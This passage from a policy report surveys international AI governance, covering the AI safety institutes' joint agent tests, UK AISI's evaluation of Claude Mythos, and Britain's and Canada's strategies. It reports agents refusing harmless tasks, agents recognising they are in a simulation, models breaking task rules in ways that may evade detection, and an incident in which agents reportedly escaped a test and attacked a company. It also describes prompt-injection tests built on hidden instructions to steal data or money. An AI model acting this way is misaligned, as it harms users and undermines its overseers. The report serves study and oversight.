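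The exercise also showed how easily a comparison can go wrong. Some translated prompts kept English names, so the models received a mixture of languages. In Cantonese, Telugu and several other languages, models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, where a blunt refusal would seem rude, models often refused less directly, so a checker looking for a plain "no" could miss it. Human checkers occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Vij and colleagues concluded that prompts should be adapted to each culture and that people still need to check the AI judge.

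Agents proved harder to test because they can use software tools as well as answer questions, for instance to read files or send money. Singapore's institute gave agents simulated tools, so that nobody could be harmed, and set three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something plainly malicious, such as a fake identity. In the second, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the third, the request was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as sending information to one of several people with the same name.

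The better agent passed about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks on average, and the other about 23%. These scores are low, but an agent could fail without doing anything harmful, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agents could not carry them out. Seah and colleagues warn that the test had so few tasks that a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

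The scores also depended on the judge. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on between 15% and 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on between 23% and 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. If two institutes tested the same agent with different judges, they could easily announce different results, and a company could quote the more favourable one.

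Human markers disagreed on some questions, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend that institutes agree on such cases before they start testing. They also found that agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. When told to invent a person and apply for a US social security number, one agent did so while treating the task as an exercise that people should use responsibly. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem, which more realistic tools can only partly solve.

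### The change of name

In December 2025 members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and announced that it would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took on the new role of coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new focus reflected members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), drew attention to the missing word.

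Members could fairly say that the new name described their work better. Even in the earlier exercises they had cared more about methods than about how safe particular models were, and Vij and colleagues did not reveal which of their two models did worse. But the name also suited the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety. Britain had already dropped "safety" from its institute's name, and the United States had done the same in June 2025, when it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both reasons probably played a part, and members probably cared more about keeping the United States as a member than about keeping "safety" in the name.

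The United States has considerably influenced the network's recent work, although it did not take part in the second or third exercises. Its institute hosted the San Diego meeting, where members discussed good practice in automated testing. NIST wrote that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the institute's own efforts, including its draft guidelines. Discussions continued at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

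In 2026 members also met in Seoul, alongside another machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance, which builds on the American guidelines. It advises independent testers on how to choose a benchmark, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper records, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members also published their views on open questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argued that testers should disclose as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or prepare a model for the test. Members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

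### What the network cannot do

The network has no power to demand access to a model or block its release. For its first two exercises, it chose models that developers had already published and that the institutes could obtain without special permission, so even a bad result could not have prevented their release. An institute that wants to test a stronger model before release has to reach its own agreement with the developer, who can decide how much time and access to offer.

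The European Commission's powers under the AI Act set the EU apart from the network's other members, and the network can make those powers more useful. If the Commission ever orders a company to withdraw a model, the company will probably dispute the tests. A testing method that ten members agreed on will be easier to defend than one that European officials devised alone.

For everyone else, much depends on the companies' goodwill. Phillips (2026) writes in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* that the UN's scientific panel came to a similar view in its first report, because AI has no equivalent of the independent checks on medicines and aircraft. Companies have reasons to cooperate, such as governments' secret knowledge of threats and the chance to reassure customers with a good result. But these reasons are weakest when cooperation matters most, such as when a company expects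 a bad result or a rival is about to release a similar model.

American participation matters more for getting access to models than for writing reports or developing methods. Bengio's team published without Washington's support, and the other institutes ran two exercises without the American one. But these institutes could not easily replace American cooperation on unreleased models, most of which belong to companies under US law. The export-control directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, showed how quickly the US government can interrupt access even to models already in use. If it barred companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign testers, the other institutes, including Britain's and Canada's, could still study models that anyone can download, but they would get access to the strongest American ones only after release, if at all.

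## What role has Britain played since Bletchley Park?

Britain has not chaired a summit since it shared the chair in Seoul in May 2024. Since then its influence has come mainly from UK AISI, which tests many of the strongest AI models before their developers release them. The institute is better funded than any similar body, but it has no legal right to see a model. In September 2026 the US government interrupted its access. By then, British ministers were two years late with the frontier AI law their party had promised.

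### How UK AISI gets to test models

UK AISI started with £100 million, far more than its American and European counterparts had, according to Ritchie and colleagues. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece that praises the institute. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year. This comparison slightly overstates Britain's lead, because other American agencies test models too. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency, for example, has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

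The money helps the institute compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It had recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one "moves as quickly as a tech startup".

Under voluntary agreements, companies let UK AISI's researchers test models before launch. The researchers examine what a model can do and how easily they can get round its safeguards, then report their findings to the developer, which decides whether to change anything. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI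 Security Institute* (2025)).

Developers get security testing in return. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that British and American government researchers found previously unknown weaknesses and attack techniques in their systems, according to the news site CyberScoop. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported.

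### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find previously unknown software flaws. Developers have commercial reasons to make their models sound powerful, so governments wanted an independent check. UK AISI had early access to Mythos. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment*, it could also compare Mythos with earlier models because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023.

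The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. The researchers then gave it a simulated company network to take over in 32 steps, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished at all. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

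The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, which included industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

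British ministers cited the result within days, in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) of 15 April. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She had an incentive to say so, but the interest is plausible, because few governments could have run these tests themselves. Without the tests, they would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

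The AI Security Institute's long record of tests also helps governments plan. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although the institute did not know whether this was the start of a faster trend. Given those figures, a health ministry that had expected to spend three years replacing old computer systems might reasonably move faster.

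### The promised law and the new name

Sunak's government put off legislation and built the institute to study severe risks. In February 2024 the government went a little further, predicting that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems. In its manifesto for the election that July, Labour promised to act sooner, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, then included legislation in his first programme for Parliament.

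No bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest this was because ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American companies. Peter Kyle had mocked Sunak for inaction, but as technology secretary he said he was dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation, and recommended "a bit of sense of humility".

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better described the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

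Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the renaming and Britain's refusal to sign in Paris as a turn away from safety and towards American priorities. The timing supports this reading of the new name, but the institute's work changed less. At Bletchley, Sunak's officials had already left bias to other bodies. In July 2025 a minister still described the institute's task as researching the risks of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce them. The institute has continued to study loss of control. In 2026 it published research on models that break the rules of a task to complete it, and warned that this behaviour could become harder to detect as models improve, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

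The bill still did not appear. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), written from within the party, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and proposed making UK AISI the regulator. In April 2026 Kendall called demands to pause AI a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests, but this did not address Labour's promise of rules for developers.

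Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pressure for an AI law grew. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by making human authorities ineffective. Parliament's human rights committee separately called for an AI bill. Sobel's bill lacks the government's support, and such bills rarely become law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes.

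Narayan gave the government's response on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government planned to amend a cybersecurity bill before the House of Lords and was considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents. It was also looking at near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

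Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She warned that the reporting duty might apply only to victims. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's records, the hospital might have to report it while the developer did not, although only the developer would know what the agent had been doing beforehand. Two weeks later the Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The government had not yet decided whether developers would have to report them.

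### Between Washington and Brussels

Britain has tied its testing closely to the United States. In 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. But these ties did not protect British users when the US directive that month led Anthropic to suspend its models. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

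An executive order issued about a week before the directive had already provided for developers to show certain models voluntarily to the US government before any other "trusted partner" sees them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, but that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

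Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain had regained its early access. When Bloomberg asked how long that would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

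Britain got its access back within weeks, partly through Narayan's lobbying, and a country with less to offer might have waited longer. But Washington made the decision. The companies might have been willing to continue, and UK AISI's expertise did not change between August and September.

The EU relies on law instead. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. This power applies to models that companies offer in the EU, so it does not guarantee tests before release, where Britain has had the advantage. British ministers also hope that lighter rules will attract investment. The Act still affects Britain, since British developers must follow it if they sell in the EU, and people in Britain may benefit when American companies change a model to comply.

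Britain does not follow Washington in everything. It has kept its tax on large digital companies. In June 2026 it also banned under-16s from using social media, which led the US Embassy to warn about the burden on American firms. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States looks less sensible "with every passing day".

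Kendall had begun to set out a broader strategy on 28 April, three weeks after the Mythos announcement. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI, she said that Britain would reduce its dependence in priority areas and become an "indispensable partner" to others, rather than try to build everything itself. She wanted middle powers to invest together in parts of the AI industry where they had an advantage, and to combine their work on security. She named Canada, Germany, France and Japan among Britain's partners, and said that its partnership with Canada already included AI security. She insisted that none of this weakened Britain's relationship with the United States.

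That last assurance may explain why the strategy has been cautious in practice. Canada and Australia were among the 20 countries that, along with the EU, backed the Call for Control in September, but Britain was "noticeably absent", as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observed. Burnham instead used his visit to the United Nations that month to present Britain as an "honest broker" and propose a single set of global principles. Britain may have stayed off the list to preserve that role. But its restraint did not win over Trump, who dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

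### Can expertise replace a law?

One argument for relying on expertise rather than legislation is that Britain has a much smaller market than the EU, so a company that disliked a British testing law could launch its model there late or not at all. Companies might also be less candid with testers who could fine them. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK calls UK AISI "one of Britain's most credible contributions to the international AI ecosystem". techUK has a reason to favour the current approach, because its members would bear the cost of a law, but the interest in the Mythos test suggests that the praise is deserved.

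Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, took the opposite view after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. He said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A law would have helped less in September than he implies. Parliament could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not force the White House to let the company share the model, so Britain would have had to go without it or waive the rule.

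The lack of a law is a bigger problem when Britain asks others to accept binding rules. Another government could fairly ask why Britain does not first impose those rules on Google DeepMind, the frontier developer within its reach. Countries sometimes negotiate a treaty before they legislate, as Britain did when it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and passed the Act to implement it in 1996. But Britain had given up its own chemical weapons in the 1950s, so other governments could judge it by what it had done. On frontier AI, they can see that two Labour prime ministers have not kept a manifesto promise.

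Britain's expertise therefore gives it more influence over how governments test models than over what they require of developers. It could gain more influence over those requirements, without creating a large new regulator, by making developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The largest companies already have to write such frameworks for California and the EU, so the extra cost would be small, and UK AISI has the staff to judge their quality.

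## What role has Canada played?

Canada has never hosted an AI summit, but it has endorsed the main text of all four, which neither Britain nor the United States has done. Canadian governments were working on international AI policy years before Bletchley, and could draw on some of the field's best-known scientists. But they have spent far less than Britain on testing models, and Canada, like Britain, has no law on frontier AI.

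### Research centres and the Global Partnership on AI

In 2017 Canada adopted the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, often described as the world's first national AI strategy. According to the Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University, it started with C$125 million and focused mainly on research and talent. The money supported three centres: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. It also paid for research chairs, to keep scientists who might otherwise have left for American universities and companies.

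Canada had good reason to invest in people. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton had developed methods behind modern AI, in some cases when few others thought they would work. But the research produced fewer Canadian companies than ministers wanted. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), nearly 70% of start-ups led by Canadians end up headquartered abroad.

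Canada also tried to build an international institution. In 2018 it joined France in proposing an expert panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, five years before Sunak proposed a scientific report on the same model. The United States objected that the panel would duplicate the OECD's work and could lead to heavy regulation. By the time the United States joined in 2020, the plan had become the Global Partnership on AI, which put more emphasis on practical projects. The partnership started that June with 15 members, including Britain, India and the European Union, but not China.

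The Global Partnership on AI was meant to help governments put the OECD's AI principles into practice. Governments set the priorities, and experts in four working groups ran studies and pilot projects on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Centres in Montréal and Paris supported the groups, and the OECD provided the secretariat. For example, the experts might work out how hospitals could share data without exposing patients' records, and a member government could then try the method.

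However, no government had to adopt what the experts produced. Much of the money came from the few countries that paid for the support centres, and the OECD had its own AI experts working on similar subjects. The partnership also had no programme for testing the most powerful models. When ChatGPT made these models a political issue, Britain organised a summit and commissioned a report instead of turning to the partnership. It chose Bengio, who had co-chaired the partnership's working group on responsible AI, to lead the report.

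In July 2024 the members of the Global Partnership on AI agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI work. The merger ended much of the duplication between the two and brought the membership to 44, but Canada lost a separate institution that it had helped to lead. In its 2026 strategy, the Canadian government still cites the founding of the partnership as proof that Canada has led the world on AI governance.

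### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

François-Philippe Champagne, who had represented Canada at Bletchley, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, about a week before the institutes' network first met. The government gave it C$50 million over five years and divided the work between two organisations. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also runs the chairs programme, funds academics to study AI safety. The National Research Council, a government agency, carries out projects the government requests, on subjects such as cybersecurity.

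The Canadian institute's original budget comes to C$10 million a year, or a little over £5 million, which is less than a tenth of what UK AISI spends. In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. Even if the institute spent all of that in a single year, it would still have less than half of UK AISI's annual budget.

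The institute has mostly contributed through research and cooperation. It took part in the network's joint tests, funds academic projects and supports the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Unlike UK AISI, it does not regularly test unreleased American models. Britain and Canada describe their roles similarly in the partnership they renewed in autumn 2026, which combines Canadian research with British testing expertise, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

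This division of labour uses the strengths of Canadian universities and means Canada does not have to build a smaller version of the UK AISI. But it leaves Canada dependent on a partner that can lose access to American models, as happened in September 2026.

The government has since given the institute a more immediate task, cyber defence. On 3 December 2026 Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced C$2 million for its research in this area, as reported in Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, the government had disclosed an apparent AI-enabled attack on its own systems, which affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online export-control system. The money should help researchers study such attacks and secure AI agents, but it is a small sum for a problem that Solomon called urgent.

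### The AI law that did not pass

Canada came closer than Britain to passing a general AI law. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced Bill C-27, which combined new privacy rules with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, and notify the minister if a system was likely to cause serious harm. Companies that failed to comply could have faced large fines.

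The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so neither companies nor their critics knew whom it would cover. It also put the industry minister, who was responsible for promoting the AI industry, in charge of enforcement. The government proposed changes in 2023, including duties for general-purpose models. A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill when it lapsed in January 2025, because Trudeau ended the parliamentary session when he announced his resignation.

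The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, criticizes industry's influence over the consultations, which it says excluded workers and civil society. It argues that Canada offered an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches at the New Delhi summit without a working AI law of its own. In its view, middle powers are credible only if they show that they can govern AI at home when companies or stronger states push back.

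That pressure is considerable. The centre cites a study which found that ten technology lobby groups had made 260 complaints to American trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Canada was among the main targets. In June 2025 Canada withdrew its tax on large digital companies to restart trade talks with Donald Trump, whereas Britain has kept its own. Other governments may reasonably wonder whether Canada would keep an AI law that Washington disliked.

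Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, an American legal analysis, is more favourable. It notes that Canada has binding rules for the federal government's own use of AI. Before a department automates a decision, such as one on a benefit claim, it must assess the possible harm. It must also tell people that it uses AI, explain decisions and give them a way to object. Just Security would like other countries to copy this approach because it holds the government to published rules that people can check. But the rules do not cover private companies, and Just Security considers weak enforcement their main flaw.

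The lack of an AI law has not isolated Canada, which by its own count signed 11 partnerships covering AI in the year before June 2026. But governments can cooperate on research and investment without regulating anyone. The lack of a law would be more awkward if Canada asked other countries to accept binding duties for AI developers, since it has not imposed them on Cohere. Canada signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in February 2025, but signing does not show how it would apply the convention to companies.

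### What the Kananaskis summit agreed

Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, succeeded Trudeau in March 2025. He appointed Solomon, a former journalist, as Canada's first AI minister, and in June he chaired the G7 summit at Kananaskis, Alberta.

The G7 leaders' statement on AI was mainly about growth. The leaders launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to find ways for governments to adopt AI faster, and a plan to help small and medium-sized companies do the same. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained that the summit had mostly ignored frontier AI. They found this surprising because the G7 had agreed a voluntary code for AI developers only two years earlier. They wanted G7 members to do joint research on dangerous capabilities, coordinate what companies disclose and share intelligence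 on AI-enabled attacks.

The Canadian government argues for concentrating on AI adoption because Canadians make little use of a technology they helped to invent. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized companies the figure was about 8%, compared with 18% in France and 26% in Germany. The government expects wider use to raise productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year, and it also points to benefits in public services. Its 2026 strategy cites a study which found that unexpected deaths on a ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto fell by 26% after the hospital introduced a system that warns staff when a patient is about to get worse. Amii's *Canadian AI at a "hinge moment of history"* (2025) quotes Solomon calling AI "a core part of the economy of the future" in September 2025.

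Some security specialists make a similar case. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that countries such as Britain and Canada cannot win a contest to build the largest models, but that models slightly behind the best are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. It adds that people will accept AI in these places only if it is safe.

These are good reasons to put adoption on the agenda, but they do not explain why frontier safety was largely absent. The United States was probably the reason. JD Vance had rejected the subject in Paris four months before, and Carney was trying to get relief from American tariffs. Instead of a general communiqué, which Trump might have refused to sign, Carney sought short statements that all seven leaders could accept. Still, several of Shamir and Khullar's proposals concerned security, including sharing intelligence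 on attacks. These might have appealed even to the Trump administration, and Carney could have used his position as chair to find out.

### Carney's Davos speech and "AI for All"

In a January 2026 speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos, Prime Minister Carney argued that Canada could no longer rely on the old international order. He described a "rupture in the world order" but said that intermediate powers were not powerless, and called on them to work together rather than compete for the favour of stronger states. On AI, he did not want them to have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the companies that run the largest data centres.

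The audience gave Carney a standing ovation. Trump withdrew Canada's invitation to his Board of Peace and threatened 100% tariffs unless Canada gave up a planned trade deal with China, according to bne IntelliNews' *Carney leads middle power coalition drive as CANZUK gains traction* (2026). The article also reported that the Canadian foreign ministry's budget was due to fall by 20%, from C$9.05 billion to C$7.22 billion, just as Carney was asking its diplomats to build new coalitions.

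The first result for AI came quickly, in February, when Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. The two countries plan to share AI models and infrastructure, do joint research and agree on common ways to evaluate AI. Solomon presented the partnership at a Canadian technology conference in September, according to *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026). In the autumn he went to Berlin to discuss AI sovereignty, according to *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026).

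Carney presented the new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June at a Toronto hospital. He warned that other countries could use AI against Canada as they had used payment systems and supply chains, according to the transcript in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. His government would therefore build important systems at home where it could, work with allies where it could not, and buy from others last. The government aims to raise the share of businesses using AI to 60% by 2034 and to add nearly C$200 billion to the economy.

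The strategy includes more than C$2 billion in spending, some of which the government had already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*. The table shows some of the main items.

| Measure | Amount | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable Canadian computing power for smaller companies | C$700 million | Sovereignty and growth |
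| Regional programmes to help companies adopt and sell AI | C$500 million | Growth |
| Fund to invest in promising technology companies | C$500 million | Sovereignty and growth |
| First "AI mission", on health care | C$200 million | Better public services |
| Help for the three research centres to turn discoveries into companies | C$130 million | Growth |
| Expansion of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Safety |

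The government also promised privacy and online safety laws, protection against deepfakes and a certificate for trustworthy AI products. These measures could prevent a good deal of harm to Canadians, particularly children, but they mostly concern how people use AI. The government promised to work with frontier developers but did not propose requiring them to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

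In *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian think tank CIGI, criticises the government for treating AI mainly as a domestic economic problem. She considers the alliance with Germany the strategy's most promising international idea, but she wants the government to say which international bodies it intends to lead and what it would do if a geopolitical crisis cut off its technology. She also wants Canada to talk to countries that do not share its values, as rivals did during the Cold War, because she thinks close allies cannot manage the risks of military AI alone.

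Canadian ministers said more about international safety that autumn. Carney signed the Call for Control in September, three days after Solomon had convened ministers from like-minded countries. Solomon told reporters that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). In October he spoke in London on Canada's strategy for democratic technology, at the event announced in Chatham House's *Sovereignty is not solitude* (2026). According to Chatham House, he called for coalitions of like-minded countries to both build and govern AI. The title of the speech answers part of Marijan's criticism, since Solomon was presenting sovereignty as something countries achieve together. But building and governing AI are different tasks, and a coalition may be good at only one of them.

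### Sovereignty, economic gain and safety

Canadian ministers often talk about sovereignty, growth and safety as parts of one programme. AI sovereignty means no foreign government or company can cut off or control the AI that a country depends on. Economic growth comes from using AI productively and from owning companies that sell it. Safety means preventing AI from doing serious harm, whoever built it.

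Sovereignty, growth and safety can support one another. If a Canadian hospital runs a Cohere model on servers in Canada, an American export directive is less likely to interrupt its work, and some of the money stays in the country. Canadian testers could also examine the model without asking Washington. Safety can help growth too, because people who distrust AI are less likely to use it. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, so convincing evidence that a product is safe could be worth a lot to the company selling it.

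But Canadian models aren't necessarily safer. Cohere's safety framework, for example, scored lowest in the review by Stelling and colleagues. In autumn 2026 the federal government took a C$1.6 billion stake in the company on terms it has not disclosed, according to BetaKit's *Q&A*. That is 32 times the new money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. As a shareholder, the government could press Cohere to do better on safety. But it would also lose money if a strict regulator delayed one of the company's products, which is a reason to keep the regulator independent of the ministers who manage the investment.

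Sovereignty and growth can conflict as well. A small manufacturer that wants to adopt AI quickly will often find an American service cheaper or more capable than a Canadian one. If the government steers it towards the Canadian product, the company may adopt AI more slowly. Canada also cannot supply all the computing power it needs soon. The government estimates that commercial users will require 5.5 gigawatts for AI by 2030, while the partnerships it was negotiating in June would provide 850 megawatts of sovereign capacity, about 15% of that. It expects foreign companies to provide much of the rest. It is also seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates, which would reduce Canada's dependence on American money but not on foreign money.

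Open-source AI shows how sovereignty can conflict with safety. The Canadian government promotes it because nobody can withdraw a model that Canadians have already downloaded, but this also makes a dangerous model impossible to recall. The independence is probably worth the risk for less powerful models, but the policy becomes harder to defend as open models approach the frontier.

The most important difference is that sovereignty can protect Canada's supply of AI but not its people from AI built elsewhere. If someone uses a foreign model to design a pathogen, Canadian data centres will not stop the disease from reaching Canada. Canada needs agreements with the countries where developers train the strongest models, which may be the same countries it wants to depend on less. Carney seems to accept this. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*,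 he reportedly agreed at the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian, France, that the United States could lead a coalition on AI risks. This is hard to square with the tone of his Davos speech, but a government can sensibly seek American cooperation on safety while buying fewer American services.

### The state and the scientists

Much of Canada's reputation in AI safety comes from people who do not speak for its government. In its 2026 strategy, the government cites the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI as an example of Canadian leadership, but the Université de Montréal organised it. Hinton's warnings carry weight because of his research, and Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report at Britain's request.

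The Canadian state helped make this possible by funding AI research when it was unfashionable and later supporting Mila, which provides part of the report's secretariat. But Canadian ministers cannot tell Bengio what to conclude, which makes his findings more persuasive to other governments. His independence also means that ministers cannot promise his support in a negotiation, and he cannot commit Canada to anything.

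Their priorities also differ. At a meeting on the report at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, Bengio called safety "the only way that we can truly reap the benefits of AI". Carney's government agrees that trust and safety come first, but it has put most of its money into adoption and Canadian companies. It counts LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montréal in 2025 to develop safer AI systems, among Canada's strengths. In its strategy, the government promises to support such research but does not say how much support it will give.

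An unnamed policy adviser at the same meeting saw little meaningful follow-up to the Davos speech. If Carney called for a pause in AI development, the adviser said, "nothing would happen", and Canada needed a coalition before it could make such demands. Another participant reported that researchers at leading American companies wanted middle powers to do more because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people who want such a coalition, but it suggests that Canada's scientific contacts may give it allies inside companies that its diplomats cannot easily influence.

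Members of Parliament have also looked for ways to use Canada's research strength. At a committee hearing in February 2026, the Bloc Québécois member Luc Thériault contrasted Canada's C$1.7 billion investment with $400 billion in the United States, according to openparliament.ca. He suggested applying the Davos idea to research, so that middle powers would work together. Such a programme would suit Canada better than competing on spending, and would give its scientists a larger budget without making them agents of the government.

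Scientists such as Bengio can warn ministers in any country about a dangerous model, but they cannot require a company to change it. Canada's government could require Cohere to publish measurable risk thresholds and let outsiders check them, either by law or as a condition of its investment in the company. The government has kept the terms of that investment secret, so Canadians cannot tell whether it has asked Cohere to do this.

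## How do the summits relate to other international AI agreements?

When ministers met at Bletchley Park in 2023, most of their governments had already endorsed at least two other international texts on AI. Governments have since added a treaty, a UN scientific panel and a dialogue between the United States and China. Britain and Canada have joined most of the multilateral efforts, but neither has yet ratified a treaty on AI.

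### The main instruments

Governments that adhere to the OECD's 2019 AI Principles promise to promote AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable. In a 2024 revision, they added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. China is not an OECD member, but it joined the other G20 governments in endorsing principles drawn from the OECD text.

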